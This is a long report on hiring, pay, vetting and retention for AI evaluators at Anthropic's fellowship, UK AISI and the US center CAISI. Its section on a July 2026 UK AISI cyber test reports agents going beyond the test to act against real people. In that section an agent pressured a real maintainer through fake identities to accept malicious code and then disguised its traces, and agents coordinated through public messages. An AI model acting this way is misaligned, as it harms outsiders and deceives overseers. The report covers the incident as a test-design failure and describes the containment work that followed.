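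The fellows didn't have to recruit human experts, as SecureBio did for ABC-Bench, because real thieves had already shown that each contract could be exploited. That made the project more manageable for a short program. The fellows could also justify releasing the benchmark by arguing that attackers already had a financial incentive to build such tools and that defenders needed them too, an argument that would be harder for a biosecurity fellow to make.

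MATS hosted Xiao and Killian, but Anthropic lists the project among its own fellows' work, so anyone adding up the two programs' results could count it twice. Xiao also co-wrote the May rerun with three of the AI Security stream's listed mentors, and so was still testing models with Anthropic's staff after the original project.

### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Some of Anthropic's published hiring figures count fellows who joined the company full time, while others count fellows who received full-time offers. Anthropic first reported that over 40% of its first cohort had joined full time. In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it wrote that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. A later posting for the AI Security stream gave the offer rate as 25–50%, probably a range across cohorts. In its call for January 2027, Anthropic reported that over 35% of fellows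 from past cohorts had joined full time.

The drop from 40% to 35% might mean only that newer graduates have had less time to be hired. If all 200 fellows had finished, 35% would be 70 people, but the total may include some who were still in the program. Anthropic says the people it hired work on AI safety, but it hasn't said how many of them test models for dangerous capabilities or published a separate figure for the security stream.

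Selection partly explains hiring on this scale. Anthropic tells applicants that it is looking for people who would be interested in a full-time job there, and a four-month project lets both sides find out whether they want to continue. The project may have made the most difference to people without a research record.

### In-house or independent testing

A fellow who joins Anthropic can still become an evaluator, but can no longer check the company's claims from outside. The same applies to the many MATS alumni who join AI companies.

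Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, published in May 2026, he wrote that he had once expected most of the safety research he cared about to fit better inside a company. He called that view "a bad take." Some work is easier there, including training at full scale and research that needs complete access to a leading model's internals. But he thinks company safety teams share habits and a degree of groupthink, so they try only a narrow range of strategies. Independent groups might find the ones that work. He also argued that government research can directly inform policy, citing officials' attention to UK AISI's Mythos results as an example.

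Joseph Bloom, who leads a team at UK AISI, wrote in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* that the institute's staff cannot have significant conflicts of interest, and that many senior people there could work for a leading AI company but have chosen not to. They therefore have little reason to please one. Bloom conceded that junior staff might hope to be hired by a company later. This concession matters for training programs because their graduates are often junior, and an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic may hesitate to embarrass it.

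Both men were recruiting for UK AISI when they wrote, so they had reason to make the institute sound attractive. But people outside the institute are also concerned about concentration. *Have we already lost*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic now has a majority of the field's safety talent, weighted by skill. That is one person's impression rather than a count, but if it is roughly right, much of the field could come to share one company's blind spots.

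The strongest argument for joining a company is that an evaluator there can change a model before anyone outside uses it. In-house staff can test early versions, examine internals and take a bad result straight to the people deciding on a release. Developers will keep building more capable models whether or not good evaluators join them, and a weak testing team would miss more problems. Junior staff can also learn from some of the field's best engineers. Ryan Kidd judges MATS by how quickly it moves people into AI safety careers, and by that standard a job at Anthropic is a success.

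Outside testers can also get access to models before release. Bloom's team, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before it was released. But outside testers usually need the developer's permission, and the developer can limit what they see.

Companies also attract people with money, including equity, which a government institute cannot offer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported in August that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock-market listing. According to one anonymous source, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission.

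A graduate with offers from an AI company and an independent organization would probably do more good at the independent organization, because the company can replace them more easily. Anthropic can choose from thousands of applicants, while CAISI had to use a hiring authority meant for severe shortages. This may not hold for someone whose research needs access to a model's internals, or who would get much better supervision at the company.

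People who take jobs at AI companies can later move to government. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's first fellows started only in 2025, so it is too early to know how many will make the same move.

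## Secondments and fixed-term appointments at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI, whose staff include former OpenAI and Google employees, is part of government and normally has to recruit by fair and open competition under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The Civil Service Commission, a regulator, permits exceptions, which UK AISI has used to hire specialists for two years at a time. Some of its staff may be on secondment from other employers. Others are temporary employees, who need an extension or another job when their term ends. All the better-paid specialists in the Commission's published data on the institute are temporary employees.

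### Exceptions to open competition

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten grounds for appointing someone without open competition, including temporary appointments (Exception 1) and secondments (Exception 3). Departments can usually make temporary appointments on their own authority, for up to two years according to Civil Service World's *Appointments row*. But they need the Commission's approval to appoint anyone at Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service (the grade of a director) or anyone whose salary reaches that band's minimum, and to extend any appointment at that level. Departments used exceptions for 6,977 appointments in 2023–24, about 7% of the total.

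UK AISI approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates Civil Service recruitment, in 2024, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The people the institute wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the institute was then part of, gave two reasons for an exception: the team had to start work quickly, and nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary AI skills.

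The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals." These let a department get approval for several appointments before it has chosen the candidates, as long as each appointment meets agreed conditions. The conditions for UK AISI covered the type of role and the hiring process, which had to include technical and behavioral interviews. The institute also had to report regularly on its use of the approvals. The Commission later expanded the pilot, raised DSIT's allowance of exceptions and offered the arrangement to other organizations.

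It is unclear how much faster hiring became, because the Commission gave no average hiring time from before or after the change. For its post on biological models, UK AISI required a screening interview, a take-home test, three more interviews and security vetting, which would be hard to fit into a week. The Commission and UK AISI also designed the arrangement together, so both have reason to call it a success.

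Open competition is meant to stop ministers and officials from giving jobs to people they know. In 2024, after a row over appointees with links to the Labour Party, the Commission reviewed departments' use of exceptions and was largely satisfied. UK AISI reduces the risk of favouritism by advertising many technical posts publicly and testing candidates' skills. But its recruiters also seek people out. Its *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advertisement describes a team that recruits people "who would not normally be available to government" and maintains a presence at conferences and in the AI safety community. These recruiters are more likely to find a MATS or ERA alumnus than an equally good virologist whom nobody in that community knows.

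### Fifteen temporary appointments and no secondments

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 has 15 entries for UK AISI, all of them 24-month temporary appointments under Exception 1.

| Type of job | Appointments |
| --- | --- |
| Software engineers and engineering managers | 4 |
| Research engineers | 3 |
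| Research scientists and research leaders | 3 |
| Head of testing | 1 |
| Data scientist | 1 |
| Information security, program management and technical engagement | 3 |

UK AISI was the only organization on the list that used these approvals to hire people outright. The other 18 entries, from four departments and agencies, are all secondments. Twelve are for lawyers lent to the competition regulator for five to eight months.

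Only one of the 15 job titles refers to testing, and none mentions biology, chemistry or hacking. The engineers and scientists may well build evaluations, but the list doesn't show how many do. Six entries are dated October 24, 2025, after the stated period. The Civil Service Commission has since published a list for October 2025 to March 2026, so adding the two lists together could count some entries twice.

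The Commission left several groups off the list. It omitted people whose names it had redacted for confidentiality, which could include intelligence staff, and people who turned the job down before starting. Appointments that it approves individually are in separate monthly lists, and people who won their jobs in open competition don't need an exception. The largest missing group may be staff below the Pay Band 2 threshold. The Commission counts pay as well as grade, so the software engineers are probably on the list because of their salaries, and lower-paid colleagues on the same kind of contract would be missing.

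DSIT's *Response* to a 2024 request for information says that many of the department's recent appointments by exception were technical staff for the institute. A companion *Response* lists one such appointment at Grade 7, well below director level. DSIT also said that it had significant numbers of secondees, but this referred to the whole department, not the institute specifically.

The published count for the institute is therefore 15 fixed-term hires and no secondments, with the number of each at lower pay unknown. Secondees may be rare partly because the institute tests AI companies' models. An engineer on loan from OpenAI, for example, would be judging the models of an employer that expected them back. Secondments from intelligence agencies or universities pose less of a conflict of interest. Secondment may be the only practical route for academics who want to keep a university post,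 because the institute's Chem-Bio posts require at least nine days' work a fortnight.

### The Chem-Bio team

UK AISI's Chem-Bio team studies whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and whether technical safeguards would prevent it. The team includes virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers, behavioral scientists and people who have long worked on chemical and biological weapons policy.

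Staff who test biological models have to find out whether good results on a computer would hold up in a laboratory. They can use published experiments, expert review or outside laboratories. They also test safeguards and brief senior officials. Experience at a defense laboratory, a public health body, a biotech company or an AI developer was an advantage for applicants to the post.

UK AISI's *Blog* summarizes two of the team's studies from October 2026. In one, researchers examined protein models whose developers had removed hazardous data before training. The filtering worked, but further training could undo its effect. In the other, they tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do that, restricting access to the originals gives less protection. Both projects needed people who understood the biology and could train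 or run models.

### The cyber team

The Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tests how well AI models can attack computer systems, act independently and do AI research. Its staff build cyber ranges, maintain a large set of shorter hacking challenges and test models before release. They work with AI developers and with the National Cyber Security Centre, the public-facing arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* notice invites security experts and software engineers of any seniority.

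UK AISI hasn't published how many of its staff came from universities, companies or intelligence agencies. The Star mentions all three, and the leaders listed on UK AISI's *About* page have those backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in spring 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's governance team, and research director Chris Summerfield came from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But the leaders' backgrounds are weak evidence of where the people who write the tests came from, and there is no comparable list for the two teams.

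### Pay

Both teams use the same pay scale. UK AISI gives these figures in its advertisement for a Chem-Bio software engineer:

| Level | Salary | Technical allowance within the salary | Pension contribution on top (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £24,150–£34,150 | £11,800 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £36,460–£46,460 | £14,100 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £41,835–£51,835 | £18,300 |
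| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £48,525–£58,525 | £22,200 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,525 | £22,200 |

The allowance lets the institute pay specialists far more than their civil service base salary. Some engineers earn more than the executive in charge of recruiting them, whose post was advertised at £81,000 to £117,800.

Even so, £145,000 is about $195,000, slightly less than the annual rate Anthropic pays its fellows, who are trainees. The British pension contribution more than covers the difference, but the total is still far below the packages for experienced staff at AI companies. According to The Star, many people at UK AISI gave up multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, and some described the job as a "tour of duty."

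Joining the institute can also mean selling shares. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few recruits hold that much equity, but a researcher with shares in a leading developer could face the same choice.

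### Who can get clearance

For many graduates of international fellowships, vetting will be a bigger obstacle than pay.

| Post | Security clearance | Nationality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chem-Bio scientist, biological models | Security Check, then Developed Vetting | Possibly any; must live in the UK |
| Chem-Bio senior software engineer | Security Check; possibly Developed Vetting | UK nationals only |
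| Cyber team | Basic check; eligibility for a Counter-Terrorist Check strongly preferred; higher for some roles | Possibly any |

Developed Vetting, the highest of these levels, typically requires about ten years of UK residence. For a Security Check, the Chem-Bio advertisements specify five years, but UK AISI's *Careers* page lists only two or more. Most technical jobs at the institute are open to almost all nationalities, with visa sponsorship, and an American leads its red team.

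ERA can help a foreign biologist get a visa for its AIxBio fellowship in Cambridge, and MATS can bring one to London, but a new arrival won't have the ten years of UK residence that UK AISI's biology team requires. The team can therefore recruit from a much smaller pool than the number of fellowship graduates suggests, though a foreign penetration tester may be able to join the cyber team. The screening makes sense because Chem-Bio staff handle information that could help someone build a weapon. But a British virologist who learns some machine learning may be more useful to the biology team than a better-trained evaluator from abroad.

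### How many people work there

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher. By the following May, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers (AISI, 2024). It now reports having more than 100 technical staff.

Some published staff totals count different groups. Bhatti (2024) gave a total of roughly 200 officials in the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, but this combined the institute with DSIT's AI policy staff. The Star reported about 100 employees in May 2026, which probably covers only technical staff. The institute's own advertisement that spring gave a total of around 250. That includes people in policy, recruitment, finance and operations, who shouldn't count as evaluators.

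UK AISI doesn't publish the size of its Chem-Bio or cyber team. The Chem-Bio team planned to greatly expand its research over the year, but the *Current openings at AI Security Institute* page listed only eight openings in October 2026, and four of them were general invitations to express interest. The only specific vacancy in either team was for the Chem-Bio software engineer.

UK AISI seems likely to hire more people. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that month that the government would invest an additional £120 million in the institute, whose budget had been £66 million a year. The government also announced £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which could compete with the institute for biologists.

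### When the two years end

The 15 people on the Commission's list started their terms in or around 2025, so most of those terms will end in 2027, and it is too early to know how many will stay. Staff who joined by exception in summer 2024 would have reached the two-year limit this summer, but UK AISI hasn't published how many got extensions or permanent jobs, and how many left.

Appointments can be extended. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), a monthly list, includes a nine-month extension for a secondee at the Department for Education. One of the ten exceptions also lets departments make some appointees permanent, and anyone can apply for a permanent post in open competition. Secondees can also return to their home employer. If that employer is GCHQ, the government keeps their skills but may lose an evaluator.

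The best-documented departure is Geoffrey Irving's. The former chief scientist started in April 2024 and announced in *Reflections on AISI* about two years later that he was leaving. He gave family reasons and called the job his favorite so far, though the timing also fits a two-year term. He planned to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, start a nonprofit for alignment research and continue to advise the institute. He would not count as retained in an evaluation role, although much of his work at UK AISI was advice and research strategy.

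Other senior jobs changed in 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her new position in September. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). These changes are weak evidence about turnover among the people who build tests.

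Records of officials who took outside jobs are slightly more useful. DSIT published its advice to six leavers in 2025, and DSIT (2026) added four for the first quarter of 2026. Two of the ten went to Anthropic. One had been deputy director for international AI policy and had to avoid contact with the UK government for three months. The other, a head of AI engineering, left on December 1, 2025, and started at Anthropic the next day, with restrictions mainly on using confidential information.

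None of the ten job titles mentions UK AISI, which is mildly reassuring. But all ten are fairly senior, and an ordinary research engineer might never appear in these records. The two moves to Anthropic at least show that the rules don't stop government AI staff from joining a developer almost immediately.

Two-year terms could create a lot of demand for new evaluators. If UK AISI had 100 technical staff on two-year terms and renewed none of them, it would need to replace 50 a year. If half stayed for a second term, the average stay would be three years and it would need to replace about 33 a year. Some staff are surely permanent and others leave early, so these figures are only rough illustrations. But even 33 a year is several times the four to eight fellows who may be in MATS's evaluation-focused biosecurity streams.

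Short terms can attract researchers who would accept two years on a government salary but not a whole career on one, and they spread evaluators' habits to other employers when people leave. But the institute keeps losing people who know how its tests work and where earlier ones went wrong. I expect that loss to be serious for a cyber range that takes months to build.

The government broke up DSIT in July 2026 (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026), and SC Magazine UK reported that UK AISI had moved to the Cabinet Office. The Commission had granted DSIT the larger allowance of exceptions. Neither body has said publicly whether the Cabinet Office inherited it.

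### The cyber test that reached real people

In late July 2026, the institute ran 122 attempts at a cyber challenge, using seven models and two cyber ranges. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten attempts, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the test.

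UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single attempt. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 attempts, or about 21%. This rate is a poor estimate of how the model would behave elsewhere, partly because the attempts influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

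In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

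The activity began on July 25. Security staff noticed it on July 28, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the attempts within an hour. The institute disclosed the incident on August 4, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it away from the institute's other systems. UK AISI had already worked hard to prevent that and had published a benchmark of models' ability to escape. But the testers had left the agents with open internet access, which they had accepted with weaker models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. They also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe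 that it could succeed only by going beyond the task.

These were failures of test design and supervision as much as of computer security. An evaluator has to check that the intended solution works, decide which websites the agent can reach, and watch what it does during the test. They also need to predict what a stronger model might try, which takes some knowledge of how attackers manipulate people.

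UK AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks to confirm that each task is solvable. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. They are also auditing old evaluations for similar behavior, and the institute planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On October 1 it reported on the security changes so far and acknowledged that work remained.

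The incident also prompted UK AISI to test whether models attempt this kind of attack in simulations. The test, published in September, found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, the institute published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

UK AISI has started recruiting for these needs. Its October openings included a call for technical staff to work on "agentic controls and forensics," which means restricting AI agents and reconstructing what they did. The cyber team's notice doesn't yet list containment among the team's duties. A fellow in MATS's Systems Security track could now have skills that UK AISI's evaluation teams need, even if they have never built a capability test.

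## Hiring and visiting researchers at the US government's AI testing center

CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It had no openings in October 2026, while its British counterpart, UK AISI, had eight. Less than a year earlier, CAISI had been looking for almost exactly the kind of people evaluation fellowships are meant to train. Researchers can join the center as federal employees or guest researchers, and NIST also has a postdoctoral program and a partnership with universities. Of these routes, only the federal jobs clearly lead to biological or cyber evaluation.

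### From an open call to no vacancies

On December 19, 2025, the center, then called CAISI, invited experts in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and computational and structural biology to get in touch about federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements or collaboration through nonprofits. They could register interest through a short form, but anyone who wanted a job also had to apply to a specific advertisement. Some of these advertisements closed quickly. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) was open for two weeks in February.

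CAISI's advertisement for a lead biologist appeared on a job board on May 1. By September 30, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, including Chem/Bio and Cyber, and none of them was hiring. On September 29, President Trump signed an order replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST may have updated the page only to change the names, so hiring may have stopped well before the update.

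NIST gave no reason for the lack of vacancies and hasn't published how many people it hired. The teams may have filled their posts, run short of money or been waiting for a permanent director.

CAISI's claim of a "severe shortage of candidates" is also weaker evidence of demand than it sounds. NIST used the same sentence when it sought a biologist to compare ways of delivering genes into cells. The wording comes with direct-hire authority, which covers whole occupations, so it doesn't show how few people can test an AI model for dangerous biological capabilities.

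### What the advertisements required

| Post | Experience required | Clearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive-cyber specialist | A year of work such as finding vulnerabilities or writing exploits | Current TS/SCI |
| Lead biologist | A year of chemical or biological evaluation of AI systems | Current TS/SCI |
| Evaluator of biological AI models | A year of research on such models, plus an understanding of their security risks | None listed |
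| Frontier Assessment technical staff | A year of AI research or software building | None listed |

A TS/SCI clearance gives access to top secret intelligence. People can apply for one only if an agency or contractor sponsors them. Requiring a clearance would have ruled out most graduates of the fellowships described so far. A MATS fellow who spent a full year on biological evaluations might have had enough experience for the lead biologist post and still been ineligible.

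CAISI wanted its lead biologist to have both a clearance and a year of evaluation experience, and very few people can have had both. The clearance requirement made an already small pool of candidates much smaller, but CAISI had a reason for it, since the job required immediate access to classified intelligence and close work with other agencies.

The cyber specialist would have spent more time deciding what to test than building the tests. NIST wanted someone to plan evaluations around the most serious threats and compare those evaluations with real attackers' methods. Applicants needed a degree in computer science, or another degree with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing.

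The evaluator of biological AI models needed the widest mix of biology and machine-learning skills. CAISI wanted this person to adapt biological models for testing, write the software, measure the uncertainty in the results and judge their importance for national security. Candidates for the senior grade might have created a widely used benchmark or model. NIST classified the post as an IT job for which education didn't count, so a biology PhD without relevant research experience was not enough.

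This was probably the best of the biology posts for a strong fellowship graduate, because CAISI listed no clearance requirement. But the graduate would still have needed a research record that few people could build in one summer.

The Frontier Assessment post suited engineers who knew little biology or hacking. NIST expected them to build evaluation software and work with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

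### The terms of a federal job

Direct-hire authority lets NIST send every applicant who meets the minimum requirements to the selecting official. NIST doesn't have to rank them or give preference to veterans, which federal employers often have to do. This should make hiring faster, though NIST hasn't published how long it took to fill these posts.

The cyber and lead biologist posts paid $121,785 to $197,200. The top of that range is slightly below Anthropic's annual rate for fellows. A research scientist post on another team had almost the same pay range, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. All employees must be US citizens and normally work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

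Most of the advertisements describe an appointment that NIST can extend up to four years without another competition. New employees may also have a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest." Someone who started in spring 2026 could finish the trial period in spring 2027. The number who stay beyond it would be a useful early measure of retention.

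### Guest researchers

A guest researcher works with NIST staff without becoming a NIST employee. The NIST host draws up a work plan and decides how long the visit will last and whether NIST will contribute money. NIST's *0693-0067 NAIS Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) notes that hosts typically extend agreements a year at a time. A virologist could keep a university post while helping CAISI design tests, and a nonprofit could lend the center an engineer.

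Foreign nationals can also be guest researchers at CAISI, although they can't be employees. NIST's Foreign Guest Researcher Program requires them to find a NIST researcher willing to sponsor the work. A home institution, exchange program or grant usually funds them, though NIST may help with living expenses.

The rules for foreign guests became confusing in early 2026. Physics Today (2026) reported that NIST was limiting noncitizens to three years, including time already spent there. In March, NIST's acting director told researchers that there was no mandated cap, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. A foreign evaluator considering a move to the US for a long project would have good reason to get the terms in writing.

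Published totals for NIST guests are too broad to show how many test AI models. Child's *Providing NIST Guest Researchers with the Tools they Need* gives 3,883 guest researchers for fiscal year 2019. Physics Today counted about 4,140 visiting associates at NIST's two main sites in 2026. NIST reported about 2,800 associates and facility users for 2024, but it counts contractors as associates, including some who do construction and maintenance.

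NIST hasn't published a figure for CAISI. CAISI offered guest arrangements in the same call in which it described its biological and cyber evaluations, so a guest could plausibly have worked on them. A guest without a clearance would have been limited to the unclassified part.

### NRC postdoctoral associates

The NRC Research Associateship is a competitive postdoctoral program that NIST runs with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Applicants must be US citizens who have held a PhD for less than five years, and they must find a NIST adviser before applying. Those selected become NIST employees for up to two years.

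NIST's *Postdoctoral Opportunities*, a page from one NIST research group, lists a base stipend of $82,764 plus moving expenses, a health plan and a retirement plan. The stipend may have risen since, because it is tied to the federal pay scale, according to NIST's *Postdoctoral Students (NRC Postdocs)*.

Only CAISI's Applied Systems team lists these associateships. That team studies how well AI works in real settings, and its uplift studies measure gains in productivity rather than in the ability to cause harm. An associate could learn to design good trials there and later use that skill in biosecurity, but the job itself would not be to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

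The program is also small. In a budget document for fiscal year 2012, NIST reported that it could hire up to 120 new associates a year across all its research fields but had money for only about 30 to 35. If recent numbers are similar, CAISI might get one or two a year, or none.

### University researchers through PREP

NIST's Professional Research Experience Program (PREP) brings in researchers at levels ranging from undergraduate to research faculty. A partner university employs them and pays them with NIST money, and they work at NIST under guest researcher agreements. NIST's *PREP FAQs* says pay depends on their level and expertise, and NIST covers tuition for graduate students. Master's students can take part for up to three years and PhD students for up to six, according to Tuskegee University.

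A PhD student could therefore get far more practice through PREP than through a summer fellowship. That practice may or may not involve dangerous capabilities, depending on the post. In July 2026, NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) advertised for a scientist to build and evaluate AI agents, including tests for misuse and security flaws. This post is the closest match, but it covers agents in general, and the notice doesn't mention CAISI.

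Two other PREP posts combine AI with a security field but have different aims. An August notice with the same title, *PREP Research Associate* (2026), was for someone to use AI to protect critical infrastructure. NIST's *Engineering Biology AI Researcher* describes an eleven-month post on protein engineering and laboratory automation, with some work on biosecurity screening. The program accepts foreign nationals with suitable visas, but NIST preferred US citizens for the biology post and the one on agents.

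| Route | Length | Pay | Who can apply | Biological or cyber evaluation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct hire | Extendable up to four years in most posts | $121,785–$197,200 for cyber and lead biologist | US citizens; some posts need TS/SCI | Yes, but no team is hiring |
| Guest researcher | Set by host, often renewed yearly | Usually a home employer or grant | Citizens and foreigners | Possible; no published count |
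| NRC associateship | Up to two years | $82,764 or somewhat more | US citizens with recent PhDs | No; evaluation methods only |
| PREP | Eleven months to several years | Depends on level | People at partner universities, including some foreigners | Related work, not clearly at CAISSI |

### A $10 million budget and no permanent director

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News. If each employee cost $250,000, including benefits and office space, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or outside experts. Six equal teams would have fewer than seven people each. The center hasn't published its staff numbers, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why even a few hires could use up a year's budget.

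The center also lost two directors in 2026. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced Burns within days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. But MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign, and AP wrote that they had fired Burns.

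The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and was a vice president at MITRE, a research nonprofit. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. Commerce gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and Commerce promised a new director within weeks, according to Quartz (2026). In November, Raman was still doing both jobs.

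AP also reported that staff had left but gave no number, so readers cannot calculate retention or tell whether the center lost people who test models or people who manage partnerships.

### Secret tests and silence in public

While its leadership was changing, CAISI also lost some of its role in cyber evaluation. On June 2, Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

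A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was reining in the center. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd responded to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and CAISI to publish where possible. He argued that public results help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models.

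The halt may not have been complete, since the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out after the letter. But AP found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

Some demand for cyber evaluators has probably moved to the NSA. Experienced government hackers with clearances may still find this work, but it is much harder for someone coming from a public fellowship to get. Because the work is secret, trainees also have fewer examples to learn from.

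### The move toward the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to work under Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. AP later cited two former officials who described an informal request for CAISSI officials to report to a White House office.

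Critics told AP that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan experts to shape policy. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center tests, had already asked policymakers to give the center more of both.

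A testing body can be open about its work even when it is close to the head of government. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July and later published a detailed account of its failed cyber test. The American center had stopped publishing while it still reported to the Commerce Department, so staying there would not have guaranteed its independence.

Still, the critics have the stronger case so far. The center has already stopped publishing regularly, and the extra money is only hoped for. Moving three senior people out of a small organization could also leave new evaluators with less supervision, even if it gives the center more influence. A larger budget, a permanent director and a return to regular publication would be good reasons to view the move more favorably.

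### Trained evaluators and a closed employer

American virologists who finish MATS's first Biosecurity cohort this month and want to test models for a government have few places to apply. CAISSI's Chem/Bio team had no vacancies at its last update, and UK AISI's biology posts normally require years of residence in Britain. SecureBio, RAND and the AI companies are more realistic options. Because the companies can pay more than the nonprofits, the lack of vacancies at CAISSI probably leads some graduates to join the developers whose models they would have tested there.

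MATS's extension or ERA's transition funding could cover part of the wait for a few people. But NIST hasn't announced when CAISI will hire again, and people with families or visas can't wait indefinitely. Some will go back to medicine, laboratory work or ordinary security jobs. If the center reopens in 2028, they may need to relearn much of the work, because the models and testing methods will have changed.

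The closure also makes training programs harder to judge. If a fellowship placed three people in government evaluation roles in 2025 and none in 2026, its teaching could have been equally good in both years. Funders should compare placements with the number of suitable vacancies before concluding that a program has got worse, and be cautious about paying for more fellowship places to meet a shortage that employers announced a year earlier.

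CAISI could make better use of people who are already trained if it sponsored their clearances and started them on unclassified tests. That would take money and a director willing to plan several years ahead. The NRC associateship is currently the only route into the center with a regular timetable. Its next deadline is February 1, and successful applicants would start in July 2027 at the earliest.

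## University scholarships for cybersecurity and AI security

Since 2001, the US government has paid for cybersecurity students' degrees through CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, in return for a period of government work. Graduates must document their jobs every year until they finish that work, so their careers are much better documented than those of MATS or Horizon alumni. But the published records mostly list employers, and an employer's name rarely shows whether someone tests AI models. Britain funds far fewer students, starting with ten, through its Laboratory for AI Security Research.

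### What scholars receive and what they owe

The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the CyberCorps scholarship program with the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Personnel Management. NSF gives grants to universities, which choose the scholars. NSF's 2026 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, sets stipends at $27,000 a year for undergraduates and $37,000 for graduate students. Scholars also get free tuition and $6,000 a year for conferences, books and training. They must be US citizens or permanent residents and agree to a background investigation for a security clearance.

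Scholars are funded for up to three years and, after graduating, must work in government for at least as long as they were funded. They have 18 months to start and five years to finish. NSF wants at least 70% of them to work in the federal executive branch. Up to 20% can work for Congress, for state, local or tribal governments, or at federally funded research centers, and up to 10% can teach at participating universities.

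Scholars who don't complete the service must repay the money, less a share for any work they have done. If they don't repay it, the money becomes a federal student loan, with interest from the date of the award. Oregon State University's *SFS Applicants* warns that the debt for three years could exceed $200,000. Scholars who graduated between 2020 and 2025 earned about $84,600 a year on average, so a debt that size would be more than two years' pay. NSF set the current repayment rules in 2023. It can cancel an obligation because of death, permanent disability or extreme hardship, and postpone one in other exceptional circumstances. Failing to find a qualifying job is not by itself a reason for cancellation.

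### The 95% placement rate

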